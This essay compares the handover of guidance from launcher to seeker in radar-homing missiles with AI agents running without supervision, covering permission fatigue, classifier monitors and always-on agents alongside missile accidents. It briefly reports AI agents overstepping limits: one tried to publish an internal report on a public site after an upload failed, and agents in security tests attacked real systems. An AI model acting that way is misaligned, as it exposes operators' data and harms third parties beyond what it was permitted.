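# Fire-and-forget missiles and unsupervised AI agents: when a system can safely act without its operator

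## How a missile passes to its own seeker, and how an AI agent comes to run alone

A fire-and-forget weapon needs no help from its launcher after launch, or after a set point in flight. Well-known examples are missiles with active radar homing, which carry a small radar to find and follow the target at the end of the flight. An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text in response to text) that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions through software tools, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or filling in forms. The operator is the person who launches the weapon or deploys the agent and answers for what it does. Both systems can reach a handover, the point at which they stop depending on outside guidance and act on their own sensing and rules.

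Engineers have worked on handing a missile's guidance over to its own seeker since the Second World War, when the US Navy built the Bat, a glide bomb and the earliest munition known to use active radar homing. Software agents that run unsupervised are far newer, and their handover is much less clearly defined.

### Command, semi-active and active guidance

Guidance methods differ mainly in where the sensor is and how long the launcher must stay involved. Under command guidance, a station on the ground, on a ship or in an aircraft tracks both the missile and the target, calculates whether their paths will meet, and sends steering orders by radio or wire. The missile itself needs hardly any sensing. But the station's radar is far from the target, so its measurements are least precise at the end of the flight, when precision matters most. Designers of modern air-defence missiles therefore mostly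 use command guidance to bring the missile near its target and another method for the final stretch.

In semi-active homing, the launcher's radar illuminates the target and the missile steers towards the reflection, which it detects with a receiver in its nose. This spares the missile a heavy transmitter and uses the good radar the launcher already has, whose large antenna gives a sharper picture than any that fits in a nose cone. But the launcher must keep the target lit until impact. The American AIM-7 Sparrow worked this way, and *Raytheon (Hughes) AIM-120 AMRAAM* (Parsch, 2002) describes two drawbacks for its pilots. The aircraft became a target itself while it held its radar on the enemy, and it had little capacity to engage several opponents at once. In the late 1970s, the US services decided that they needed a medium-range missile with a true fire-and-forget capability.

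The AIM-120 AMRAAM (Advanced Medium-Range Air-to-Air Missile) uses active homing, meaning the missile carries both the transmitter and the receiver. Hughes won the design competition in December 1981, but the programme then ran into technical problems and severe cost overruns, and the Air Force didn't declare the missile operational until September 1991. According to NAVAIR's *AMRAAM*, a fact sheet from the US Navy's air systems command, 42 countries have bought it.

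### The phases of the flight

On a long shot, an "active" radar missile flies most of the way with its radar off, despite the name.

Before launch, the aircraft's fire-control system predicts where the missile and the target can meet and programs the missile's autopilot to fly there. After launch, the missile flies on inertial guidance: onboard instruments measure its acceleration and rotation, and the autopilot calculates its position from these measurements without using any outside signal. If the target turns in the meantime, it may be far from the predicted meeting point, so the launch aircraft keeps tracking it and sends corrections over the datalink, the radio connection to the missile. A correction sent before the missile's own seeker has found the target is called a mid-course update. Another fighter or an airborne radar plane can also send these updates. On test ranges, the link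 may also carry a self-destruct order, in which case a fault in the link can endanger people living along the coast.

Once the target is within range of the missile's radar, the seeker (the sensor that finds and tracks the target) switches on and the terminal phase begins. According to NAVAIR, the pilot may then perform evasive manoeuvres while the missile guides itself to the target.

The seeker turns on late because its radar is small and has little power. The radar has to fit inside a narrow missile body and run on a battery, since a rocket motor generates no electricity, so it can detect an aircraft only at short distance. For most of a long flight, the launcher's large radar tracks the target better. Near the target, the missile is much closer than the launcher, and its own measurements are more accurate and harder to jam. The handover therefore comes roughly when the missile's information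 becomes better than the launcher's. This would be a sound engineering reason for independence even if the pilot had no wish to get away.

The acquisition basket is the region that a seeker searches when it switches on (Parsch calls it a "homing basket"). All the earlier phases are meant to bring the missile to that region while the target is inside it. The seeker then receives radar reflections, which do not show which aircraft the pilot meant, so it may lock onto anything inside the basket. Mid-course updates keep the intended target inside the basket and keep the basket over a patch of sky that the launcher has recently scanned. If the pilot turns away before the seeker switches on, neither is assured.

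Parsch calls the AMRAAM "a true fire-and-forget weapon" only when it is fired at short range, where it can use its own radar without waiting for updates. The label describes a particular shot more than a model of missile, since the same missile needs outside help for much of a long flight but hardly any for a short one.

### The loop inside an agent

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys the literature and finds no standard definition of an AI agent, even among the leading companies. OpenAI emphasizes that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasizes that the language model directs its own process and tool use.

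*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, works. The program around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the program executes it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message to the user with no further tool call.

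Bolin calls this whole sequence one turn. A turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, and the agent can make many of them guided only by the results of earlier ones. Suppose a user asks the agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's documentation. In a single turn, the agent can read the existing file, draw the diagram, save the new version and report that it is done. The user sees a one-sentence report, but the main product is the changed file on the disk. The end of the turn is a natural check-in, when the operator can see what the agent has done and correct or stop it. In Bolin's example, the user complains that the diagram lacks a bike shed, and a new turn begins.

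All the text the model uses at a given step must fit in its context window, the maximum amount it can handle in one query. Codex sends the conversation history with each query, so the prompt keeps growing. When the prompt passes a set limit, Codex compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter list of items meant to represent what has happened so far. In an early version the user had to start this by hand, but now it happens automatically, whether or not anyone is at the keyboard. This affects supervision because the operator's instructions share the window with file listings and error messages. After compaction, an instruction typed early in a long run remains only to the extent that the shortened version preserves it or the program inserts it again.

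The same goes for some of an agent's permissions, which are partly just text. Ahead of the user's request, Codex places a message that describes which folders the agent may write to, what network access it has and when it should ask before running a command. A sandbox is a firmer limit because software outside the model confines what a command can touch, whatever the model outputs. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the command tool that Codex supplies, and that tools a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

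The credentials an operator hands over (passwords, access keys, payment details) determine how far outside its own machine an agent can act. They correspond loosely to a missile's range, with the large difference that physics sets the range. An agent's reach can be wide. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, which covers agents that companies build for their staff, lists attached files, memory, connected apps, workplace chat channels, and schedules and triggers among the things an agent can draw on.

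An operator who wants to keep control can approve actions one at a time, follow the steps as they appear, pause the agent or press a stop button. *Safety and approvals*, the French company Mistral's guide to its agent Work, warns that the stop button carries no guarantee, and that if an action has already reached an outside system the user should "consider it as done". A sent email, like a missile that no longer takes updates, can't be corrected. But the agent may have many more actions ahead of it, and a stop that comes too late for one can still prevent the rest.

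### How supervision lapses

Guidance passes to a missile's own seeker once per flight, by design, whereas an AI agent more often comes to run alone gradually, perhaps without anyone ever deciding that it should.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this prevents users from starting a large task "and walk[ing] away". Some developers turned off all the checks, using an option whose name includes the word "dangerously". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed, and that 62% of users have used the bypass or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

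Users who do get prompts approve 97% of them. We can't conclude much from that alone, because most commands are routine and deserve approval. But Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and, partway through, one permission prompt was swapped for a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers had nothing at stake, and people guarding their own files might do better. Anthropic was also making the case for a product. But the stakes were the same throughout the session, so low stakes do not readily explain the decline. The decline looks like fatigue, which means that an agent can have a check-in before every action and still run more or less unsupervised.

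Anthropic's remedy is to have software check the agent's actions in place of the operator. Since August 2026, new sessions on most of its individual and team plans start in auto mode. In this mode, a classifier examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

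One of the blocked actions that Anthropic describes from its own offices resembles the acquisition basket problem. After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent's fallback was to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Both places could have held the report, but the agent couldn't tell from the failed upload that the operator could have wanted it only on the internal drive.

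An agent can also end up acting without approval because of a setting that someone chose once, probably with one job in mind, and that still applies to later jobs nobody had thought of. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an "Always allow" choice that ends repeated prompts for supported actions, though OpenAI doesn't offer it for actions that need additional safety review. OpenAI's workspace agents need human approval by default before they write to a connected app, but whoever builds an agent can change that.

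The operator may also go home while the agent is running. At Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, research agents work overnight and engineers review the finished code changes in the morning. If the agent runs on a schedule or responds to a trigger, the operator may be absent at the start as well.

Dots, which OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026, go further, because they can begin work that no one has requested. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents". Each dot has its own computer, can use the apps the user connects, and keeps working between conversations. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says the user chooses what it can do alone and can pause it at any time. At first only Pro subscribers could have one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the reporter Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that this was because dots need a lot of computing power and a limited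 release would help the company learn how people use them. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan. Dots can now also sign in to websites through a password manager.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example of acting unprompted. A dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago has become $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. OpenAI's release notes, *Примітки до релізу* (2026), describe a stricter process for purchases, in which the user reviews the merchant, the items and the total, then authorises the payment by face or fingerprint, and the agent never has the real card number.

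This arrangement reverses the missile's order of events. A pilot chooses the target first, and the missile does the rest without further approval. A dot may find the task for itself, and the human decides late, just before the step that is hard to undo. In principle this is the more cautious design, because the user decides once the facts are known. It depends on the user reading what is on the screen. Fingerprint requests for purchases are rarer than prompts to approve shell commands and probably get more attention, but users do not always understand their role. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

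A more important difference is what prompts the handover. A missile goes alone when its own sensor becomes better than the one guiding it. An agent often goes alone because its operator is tired, busy or asleep, which doesn't improve the agent's information. An agent halfway through a job has read files the operator never opened and may have the best information about the state of the work, but the operator is still the best source on what they would accept.

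It also matters who gains from the independence. The American services wanted a fire-and-forget missile largely so that the pilot would no longer have to fly towards the enemy with the radar on. That does not protect an airliner or a friendly aircraft that happens to be inside the basket. An agent's operator gains a free evening or a night's work, while a mistake may harm the recipient of a message or a stranger whose computer the agent has reached. Short range, a battery that runs down, a working link or a narrow set of permissions might each make it safe for a system to act without its operator. Which of them do, and do they protect the operator, the target or the bystander?

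## Air-to-air missiles: what range, battery and datalink decide

The AIM-54 Phoenix entered US Navy service in about 1974 as the long-range weapon of the F-14 Tomcat fighter. The Navy wanted to stop Soviet bombers before they came close enough to attack an aircraft carrier. A Tomcat could fire six Phoenixes at six different targets almost at once, which no American fighter had been able to do before. The AMRAAM, which followed in 1991, is much smaller and fits on most Western fighters. The Meteor, built by the European company MBDA and in service since 2016, has an engine that runs for much more of the flight. On a long shot, all three use outside guidance first and then finish on their own radar. How well that works depends largely on the distance to the target, the missile's battery and the datalink.

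### Range

A missile fired at close range needs little help because the target has little time to move. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second can be at most 2.5 km from its last measured position after ten seconds, but up to 15 km away after a minute. The area it could have reached grows with the square of the time, so doubling the time a missile flies without an update makes that area up to four times as large. The true area is smaller because aircraft need time to turn. At short range the Phoenix, like the AMRAAM, needs no updates.

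A missile also loses energy over distance. The rocket motor of a Phoenix or an AMRAAM burns out early, and the missile coasts the rest of the way, losing speed to drag and losing more whenever it turns. Late in a long flight, it may receive an accurate correction but be too slow to follow it. On 9 September 1999, a US Tomcat fired a Phoenix at an Iraqi MiG-23 that was heading south into the no-fly zone. The Iraqi pilot turned and fled north, and the missile eventually hit the ground. It may well have missed whatever updates it was sent.

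The Meteor is meant to ease this problem with a ramjet, which burns its fuel with air taken in during flight. This engine can push for longer and leave the missile more speed for the last turns. But a more distant target has more time to move before the missile arrives, so a missile with a longer range depends more on outside information during the flight, even if its own seeker is excellent.

### Battery

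These missiles typically run on a thermal battery, whose salts are solid and inert in storage until heat melts them at launch. The battery then delivers a strong current for a short time and cannot be recharged. This limits both the power of the seeker's radar and how long the missile can operate.

The limit on power matters because a radar's signal weakens on the way out and again on the way back. The echo's strength falls with the fourth power of the distance, so a radar needs sixteen times the power to detect the same aircraft twice as far away, if nothing else about the radar changes. A missile's battery can't supply enough power to extend the range much. As the missile closes in, though, the echo becomes sixteen times stronger each time the distance halves.

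The launcher's radar gains much less, because it stays far behind. The same error in measured direction produces a larger error in position as the distance grows. An error of a tenth of a degree misplaces a target by about 100 metres at 60 km, but only about 5 metres at 3 km. The handover works because the missile's radar eventually gives the better position. If the missile stopped using the launcher's data before then, it would lose useful information and gain nothing.

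The missile now has better evidence about the target's position, but not about whose aircraft it is or whether the pilot who fired still wants to hit it.

The battery also limits how long a missile can operate, because a missile with a flat battery can neither sense nor steer. Designers do run into this limit, since the AIM-120D, the latest main version of the AMRAAM, owes part of its longer range to a more efficient battery. But the limit does little to protect bystanders, because most flights end within a few minutes anyway.

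Iran faced a different battery problem, which was supply. It had bought Tomcat fighters and Phoenix missiles before the 1979 revolution, but afterwards the United States mostly refused to supply parts. The missiles needed fresh thermal batteries, which only American suppliers made, and by late 1987, near the end of the war with Iraq, Iran had fewer than 50 working Phoenixes. The US government couldn't control where Iran fired the missiles, but it could make them unusable over time by withholding a part that wore out. The embargo didn't fully work, because Iran found a clandestine source that sold it batteries for up to $10,000 each.

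### Datalink

Mid-course updates matter most when the target manoeuvres, as a pilot who knows that a missile is coming usually will. Britain's Royal Air Force first chose the AMRAAM for its Tornado F3 fighters without the option of these updates. Tests then showed that, beyond visual range, it was less effective than the older Skyflash, a semi-active missile. The Skyflash relied throughout its flight on the Tornado's radar, which was far stronger than the one in the AMRAAM's nose. The AMRAAM did worse because, without updates, it had to act alone too early.

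A lost-link rule sets in advance what a system does when it can no longer reach its operator, and the two American missiles had different ones. If the Tomcat's radar lost the target before the Phoenix had switched on its own radar, the Phoenix "went dumb", meaning it flew on with no guidance. An AMRAAM that stops getting updates flies to the last predicted meeting point and searches there. That gives it a better chance of a hit, but its seeker may start looking in a patch of sky that nobody has checked for some time. A Phoenix that had gone dumb was less likely to home on an aircraft other than its target, though it still came down somewhere with a warhead on board. Its loss of guidance was probably a limit of the older system more than a safety measure.

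The updates can come from an aircraft other than the one that fired. Fighters and radar planes share tracks, which are running records of each aircraft's position and movement, over a common radio network. Tomcats exchanged data this way with the Navy's E-2C Hawkeye radar planes. A second aircraft, which may have a better view or be in less danger, can send its track of the target to the launch aircraft to relay to the missile, or directly to the missile if both have the right equipment. However, both crews have to mean the same target. Two radars rarely agree exactly on a position, and when several aircraft fly close together, a crew may attach a track to the wrong one. The arrangement also splits the operator's role, because one pilot fires the missile and someone else supplies the information that steers it.

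With a one-way link, the pilot sends updates but gets nothing back, so he or she has to rely on the aircraft's estimate of when the missile's seeker will take over. The AIM-120D and the Meteor have two-way links. A Meteor can report its condition and whether its seeker has found a target, and the pilot can direct it to a different target in flight. This is the closest any of these missiles comes to a check-in. The pilot can keep supporting the missile until its seeker reports a lock, and then leave. But a lock on the wrong aircraft may produce the same report as a lock on the right one.

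### Supporting the missile or turning away

The US military measured the danger of having to guide a missile until it hits in mock combats at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada between 1974 and 1978. Fighters armed with the semi-active Sparrow had to keep their radar on the target until the missile arrived. This gave their opponents time to fire heat-seeking missiles, so both sides were counted as killed. The result was a large part of the case for building the AMRAAM.

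An active seeker shortens the time a pilot is exposed but does not eliminate it. A fighter's radar faces forward, so a pilot who is still tracking the target has to keep flying roughly towards an enemy who may have fired a similar missile. The pilot can slow the approach by turning partly aside, keeping the target near the edge of the radar's view, or can turn away completely before the missile's seeker is active.

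Turning away early protects the aircraft but leaves the missile flying on old information. If the target holds its course, this may make no difference. If it turns, it may be outside the acquisition basket when the seeker switches on, and the missile will find nothing, or perhaps another aircraft. Supporting the missile for longer improves the odds of a hit but keeps the pilot in danger. The best time to turn away depends on how long remains before the seeker switches on, what the enemy has fired, and whether another aircraft can take over the updates.

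The timing of the handover depends on the chance of a hit and the shooter's survival, not on the safety of people outside the fight. Longer support helps them somewhat, because it keeps the basket around the aircraft the pilot chose, but a pilot under fire has a strong reason to cut it short. Whether the timing is also safe for a nearby airliner depends on luck or on precautions that somebody took before launch.

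### What protects everyone else

Those precautions mostly concern identification and the choice of airspace. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition's air commander required pilots to tell friend from foe electronically before firing beyond visual range. The Tomcat lacked the necessary equipment, which was the main reason Air Force F-15s flew the patrols over land. The Tomcat's missile could reach aircraft much farther away than its crew could identify to the required standard, so the commander limited the missile's use. The Pentagon's later policy on autonomous weapons also relies on such procedures when it classes fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous.

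Pilots can also misidentify a target. In April 1994, two F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. An AMRAAM destroyed one helicopter and a heat-seeking Sidewinder destroyed the other. Both missiles hit the aircraft the pilots had chosen, unlike the anti-ship missiles that have selected the wrong ship themselves. Better seekers would only have made the missiles more likely to hit the wrong aircraft. A correction after launch could in principle have helped, but only if somebody had noticed the error during the very short flight.

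More recently, a missile hit a house in the Polish village of Wyryki-Wola. Russian drones had crossed into Poland on the night of 9 September 2025, and Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s went up to intercept them. *Rakieta w Wyrykach, Dlaczego śledztwo zostało utajnione?* (2026), in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, reports that prosecutors identified the missile as an AIM-9X Sidewinder, a short-range heat-seeking missile, from one of the F-35s. Early accounts had said it was an AMRAAM from an F-16. The warhead exploded on the house and damaged neighbouring buildings and two cars, but nobody was hurt, according to hromadske's *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026).

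The prosecutors found no crime, because the pilot had fired on a commander's order to protect populated areas from the drones. They did not disclose whether the missile had missed or malfunctioned. According to an earlier Polish press report cited by Rzeczpospolita, the missile had a technical fault and angled down towards the village almost immediately. If that is right, the shot endangered people on the ground even though it was short-range and had a lawful target, and the timing of any handover did not cause the danger.

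### The launch over Estonia in August 2018

On 7 August 2018, a Spanish Eurofighter from NATO's Baltic air-policing mission was exercising over Estonia with three other aircraft. At 15:44, its pilot accidentally fired an AMRAAM about 6,000 metres above the village of Pangodi. The missile flew roughly north-west. DFRLab, a group that studies disinformation, notes in *#BalticBrief* (2018) that this took it away from Russia. The authorities put its last presumed position about 40 km north of the city of Tartu.

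To fire an AMRAAM, a pilot normally switches on the master arm, which enables the aircraft's weapons, then selects the missile and triggers the launch (The War Zone, *Whoops! Spanish Eurofighter Jet Accidentally Fires An Air-To-Air Missile Over Estonia*, 2018). *Spanish Eurofighter Performs Unauthorized Missile Launch During NATO Exercise* (Molenda, 2018) describes a possible shortcut, a "visual mode" that lets an outnumbered pilot fire quickly with fewer checks. Investigators were then looking into whether the Spanish pilot had engaged this mode by mistake, but the published findings do not confirm that.

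In February 2019, the Estonian Ministry of Defence officially reported that the cause was the pilot's failure to follow safety rules, not a systematic error (*Estonia concludes its investigation of AMRAAM air-to-air missile incident last year*, 2019). The ministry considered the existing rules sufficient if crews followed them. Spain's air force had already reached the same conclusion in its own inquiry. It found the pilot, an experienced officer, negligent but with unspecified mitigating factors, and imposed the minimum penalty of a week's pay or 14 days' arrest, according to an El País report cited in Estonian World's *Minimum penalty for the Spanish pilot who fired a missile*.

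It is not known whether the missile's self-destruct worked. The day after the launch, the commander of Estonia's air force, Colonel Riivo Valge, said that the missile had "in all likelihood" exploded in midair. He also put the chance that searchers had found its landing site at 95% (ERR News, *Estonian Defence Forces determine location where launched missile exploded*). But at the suspected site, in the Endla nature reserve, soldiers dug away half a metre of soil with an excavator, searched the clay below with detectors that reached about six metres down, and inspected some 200 hectares by eye. ERR News' *Defence Forces fail to find Spanish Eurofighter missile in Endla reserve* reports that the head of the bomb-disposal centre concluded that the missile had not come down in the area they inspected.

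A bog in the search area caught fire on the evening of the launch. ERR News' *Defence ministry ends Spanish missile investigation, pilot error to blame* (2019) attributes small bush fires to the impact, but this is hard to reconcile with the fact that soldiers found no trace of an impact. Burning debris from a midair explosion might also have started a fire, so the fire doesn't show whether the missile hit the ground or exploded in the air.

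The missile could not return and land like a recalled aircraft. A command could at most have destroyed it or steered it somewhere harmless, and neither kind of command appears in the Estonian findings. Officials spoke only of a built-in self-destruct, which apparently needs no outside order. At supersonic speed the flight can't have lasted more than a few minutes, so only the pilot or someone else already watching could have acted in time.

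The people on the ground responded far too late. Valge told Postimees, in *Information needed to be checked*, that his staff had a first report within minutes but needed half an hour to verify it. About an hour and a half passed before the real recovery operation began. Radar had tracked the missile, but not well enough to determine its path or point of impact.

Civil aircraft were safe because the organisers had reserved the training area and cleared it of other traffic, as the Estonian Ministry of Defence points out. That precaution did not depend on the pilot, the link or the seeker working properly, but it did not protect the three other aircraft in the exercise, any of which the missile might have hit. The missile's range was limited, but the Russian border, about 60 km east of Pangodi, was probably within an AMRAAM's reach, so the direction of the shot mattered a good deal.

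The battery must have run down within minutes of the launch, and after that the missile could no longer home on anything. But any remains, including the warhead, might still have been dangerous, and for that reason the ministry was still asking residents to report them when it closed its inquiry more than six months later.

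## Anti-ship missiles that found the wrong ship

The missile lost over Estonia hit nobody, but two anti-ship missiles that went astray around peacetime exercises each killed a civilian sailor, one off Hawaii in 1988 and the other off Taiwan in 2016. Neither navy attributed its accident to a faulty seeker.

Like the AMRAAM, anti-ship missiles typically switch on a radar seeker near the end of their flight. A ship is a large metal object on a fairly flat surface, so radar can find it easily, but telling it apart from another ship is much harder.

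### The Jag Vivek

On 12 December 1988, a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet from the aircraft carrier Constellation fired a Harpoon missile at an old hulk during an exercise. The missile instead hit the Jag Vivek, an Indian freighter bound for Singapore, about 80 miles north-west of the Hawaiian island of Kauai. The missile carried no explosive, but it tore into the ship's superstructure near the radio room and killed a crewman, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988). The Indian Embassy also reported several injuries, which the newspaper could not confirm.

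According to Deseret News' *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship killing 1* (1988), the Navy's explanation was that the shot had passed so near the freighter's course that the seeker locked onto the freighter. So the seeker did what it was designed to do, finding a ship within its search area and steering the missile to it. AI agents have since made a comparable mistake in security tests, attacking real systems as if they were the test targets.

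The Harpoon has a partial safeguard. *Army of None*, a history of autonomous weapons by former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, describes a mode in which the seeker stays off until the missile reaches a chosen location, so that it can fly past other ships on the way. This protects ships along the route, but not other ships near the target.

The Navy and the captain of the freighter Jag Vivek disagreed about why the ship was there. The Navy said the ship was in restricted waters. It had closed several thousand square miles of ocean, issued a notice four days ahead and broadcast warnings by radio. The captain, P.M. Mirchandani, said the missile range had given him a course to steer and then, 40 minutes before the missile struck, told him he was clear of the area. Both accounts could be true if the range mistakenly told him he was clear. A Navy spokesman promised an inquiry would look into the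 captain's claim.

The freighter's movement during the missile's flight probably mattered much less than whether anyone knew at launch that it was there. The Los Angeles Times gives the Harpoon's nominal range as 65 miles and its speed as 684 miles an hour, so the flight lasted less than six minutes if the shot was within that range. A freighter making 15 knots moves about one and a half nautical miles in that time. It would have moved ten in the 40 minutes since the reported all-clear. The Navy said that it was standard practice to survey the area thoroughly before firing, but a survey goes out of date as ships move.

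The pilot fired from beyond visual range of both ships, so even with a working datalink he or she might have had no reason to send a correction.

Even with an up-to-date position, a missile can hit a bystander that is too close to the target. In May 2020, a missile from an Iranian frigate killed 19 sailors aboard the Konarak, a support vessel from the same navy. The Konarak had been setting out practice targets and reportedly had not moved far enough away. The missile may have locked onto the Konarak because it was the largest object there, or the frigate's crew may have selected it by mistake.

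### A launch without a target

On the morning of 1 July 2016, the crew of a Taiwanese patrol ship docked at the Zuoying naval base in Kaohsiung were preparing for an exercise and were supposed to be running a simulated test. According to the Taipei Times (2016), Petty Officer Kao Chia-chun mistakenly connected the plugs that carry launch orders to a missile launcher, and a live Hsiung Feng III, a Taiwanese supersonic anti-ship missile, flew towards the Taiwan Strait.

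About two minutes later, according to the Navy's account to the Central News Agency (2016), the missile hit a fishing boat, the Hsiang Li Sheng. DW's *Taiwan admits accidental missile launch* (2016) puts the distance at about 75 km and describes the boat as a 60-ton trawler. The missile killed the captain, Huang Wen-chung, and injured the three other crew members. *Fisherman killed in missile mishap* (Pan, 2016) reports that the missile went through the stern without exploding and sank. Another vessel towed the boat back to Kaohsiung, although some early headlines said the boat had sunk too.

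Nobody meant to hit the Hsiang Li Sheng or anything else. The Hsiung Feng III uses an active radar seeker in the last part of its flight. The seeker probably found the trawler and guided the missile to it, because an unguided missile would be very unlikely to hit one small boat in a wide strait. If so, the missile's ability to find a target without its operator made the accident worse, since an unguided missile would most likely have fallen into the sea.

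The Central News Agency's *Poor discipline blamed for Navy's July missile accident* (2016) reports that the defence ministry blamed the crew's failure to follow procedure and poor supervision. In 2017 a court convicted three men of causing death by negligence. According to the Liberty Times, the longest sentence, two years in prison, went to Kao's supervisor, Chen Ming-hsiu, who should have been checking Kao's work. Kao, who made the error, was sentenced to 18 months, and the ship's weapons officer to 14 months.

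That emphasis makes sense, because with only two minutes of flight, anything that could have saved Huang had to happen before launch.

### The anti-ship Tomahawk

Both of those flights were short. The US Navy's anti-ship Tomahawk, which was in service from 1982 to 1994 but never fired in combat, could fly for much longer. Its planners knew from the start that the target would move during the flight.

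The missile combined the Tomahawk airframe with a guidance system derived from the Harpoon's. *Tomahawk Part 2*, a post on the naval-history blog Naval Gazing that draws mainly on the historian Norman Friedman, gives its effective range as about 250 nautical miles. No sensor aboard a ship or submarine could find and identify a target that far away. The Naval Submarine League judged that a submarine without outside reports could apparently use the missile only at under 50 miles.

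The Soviet Navy had the same problem and used aircraft to spot targets and send updates to its missiles in flight. American submarine doctrine put stealth first, which ruled that out. Like fighter pilots who turn away early, submarine crews left their missiles without help partly for their own safety.

The Americans instead built a computer network that combined reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and radio direction-finders into one picture of sea traffic. Many sources reported only now and then, so between reports the system estimated each ship's position from its last known course and speed. In the early 1970s, a report typically took several hours to reach the ship that would fire. The finished system usually cut this to less than an hour.

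### How quickly a report goes stale

Suppose an enemy ship can make 20 knots and nobody has seen it since its position was last reported. It could have gone in any direction, so it is somewhere inside a circle around that position whose radius is its top speed multiplied by the age of the report. After 30 minutes the radius is 10 nautical miles and the area is about 314 square nautical miles. After an hour the radius is 20 and the area about 1,257.

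Now add neutral ships, at a density of one per 100 square nautical miles. The expected number of bystanders is the density multiplied by the area:

expected bystanders = density × π × (speed × age)²

This gives about 3 neutral ships after half an hour and about 13 after an hour. A seeker that could not tell ships apart and picked one at random would hit the right one roughly one time in four in the first case and one in fourteen in the second. The table adds two more ages and a quieter stretch of ocean with one neutral ship per 10,000 square nautical miles.

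| Age of report | Radius (nautical miles) | Area (square nautical miles) | Bystanders, busy water | Bystanders, quiet water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5 | 79 | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| 30 minutes | 10 | 314 | 3.1 | 0.03 |
| 1 hour | 20 | 1,257 | 12.6 | 0.13 |
| 1½ hours | 30 | 2,827 | 28.3 | 0.28 |

The circle contains an average of one bystander after 17 minutes in the busy water and after about 2 hours and 50 minutes in the quiet water. No single time limit would suit both places, because the need for an update depends on how busy the water is as well as on the age of the last report.

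The report's age should be measured when the seeker switches on, so it includes the flight time. A Tomahawk cruises at about 480 knots and needs about half an hour to cover 250 nautical miles. If the report was already an hour old at launch, the last row of the table applies. If a mid-course update provides a fresh position five minutes before the seeker switches on, the radius shrinks to under 2 nautical miles and the expected number of bystanders in busy water falls to about 0.09.

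The circle is a worst case in one respect, because most ships hold a steady course for long periods and a good estimate of that course greatly narrows the search. But a warship that expects an attack has good reason to change course. Merchant ships also cluster in shipping lanes and near ports, so an average density can badly understate the danger where a navy is most likely to fight.

### Why the Navy gave it up

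To make up for old information, the Tomahawk flew a search pattern when it reached the target area. Naval Gazing gives the missile's range as 450 nautical miles without a search and 250 with one. The difference, about 200 nautical miles, is around 25 minutes of flying. Fuel eventually ended the search, but in that time the missile could search more sea and so find more ships the operator knew nothing about.

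The Navy also wanted the missile to search for radar signals from the intended type of ship. This works only if the target's radar is on, though ships tend to switch it on when they detect incoming missiles.

In one simulation in the 1980s, 139 missiles scored 17 hits on the intended target, 53 on other enemy ships and 8 on neutral ships. The remaining 61 apparently hit nothing. The Navy had wanted 90% to hit the intended target, but only 12% did. Naval Gazing argues that hitting some enemy ship half the time is not bad, and in an all-out war with the Soviet Union a commander might well have agreed. But about one hit in ten was on a neutral ship, which is the more relevant figure for neutral shipping. That figure would change with the number of neutral ships in the area, so it isn't a general error rate for the missile.

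Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on the missile in the 1980s, told Scharre that it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". He doubted that what he knew at launch would still be true when the missile arrived. He also worried about wasting one of his few, expensive missiles on a search that found no valid target. When asked what he would most want in a future missile, he chose a datalink over more autonomy.

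The Navy converted its anti-ship Tomahawks to attack targets on land, partly because demand for land attack was growing and the Soviet fleet they were meant to sink was no longer the main threat after the Cold War. But McGrath's account suggests that officers' reluctance to endanger neutral ships had limited the weapon's use well before then.

The tracking network stayed in use longer than the missile did. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition navies used the network to enforce the blockade of Iraq, sending ships and aircraft to vessels that looked suspicious. The same kind of position report was good enough for this job because a crew that reached the wrong ship could see its mistake and leave.

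### Seekers that can tell ships apart

These seekers are old, and modern ones are designed to recognise the ship they are meant to hit. The US Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) combines several kinds of sensor for this purpose. Before the missile entered service, the shipping news site gCaptain expected it to be able to sink one particular ship in a convoy or a busy shipping lane.

The reply is strong, because a seeker that accepted only warships as targets would probably have ignored a 60-ton trawler, and Huang might have lived. It might also have ignored the Jag Vivek, though the intended target there was an empty hulk, which could be harder to tell from a freighter than a working warship with its radars on would be.

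Better recognition has the same effect in the formula as a lower density of ships. If a seeker correctly rejects 19 of every 20 bystanders, it might still confuse about 0.6 of the 13 in the hour-old circle with the target. Because the circle's area grows with the square of the report's age, the report lasts √20, or about 4.5, times as long, rather than 20 times. In the busy water, the point at which one confusable bystander is expected moves from 17 minutes to about 76. This also assumes that the seeker's mistakes are spread evenly, but an enemy may disguise a warship as a merchant ship, and some innocent ships may resemble the target.

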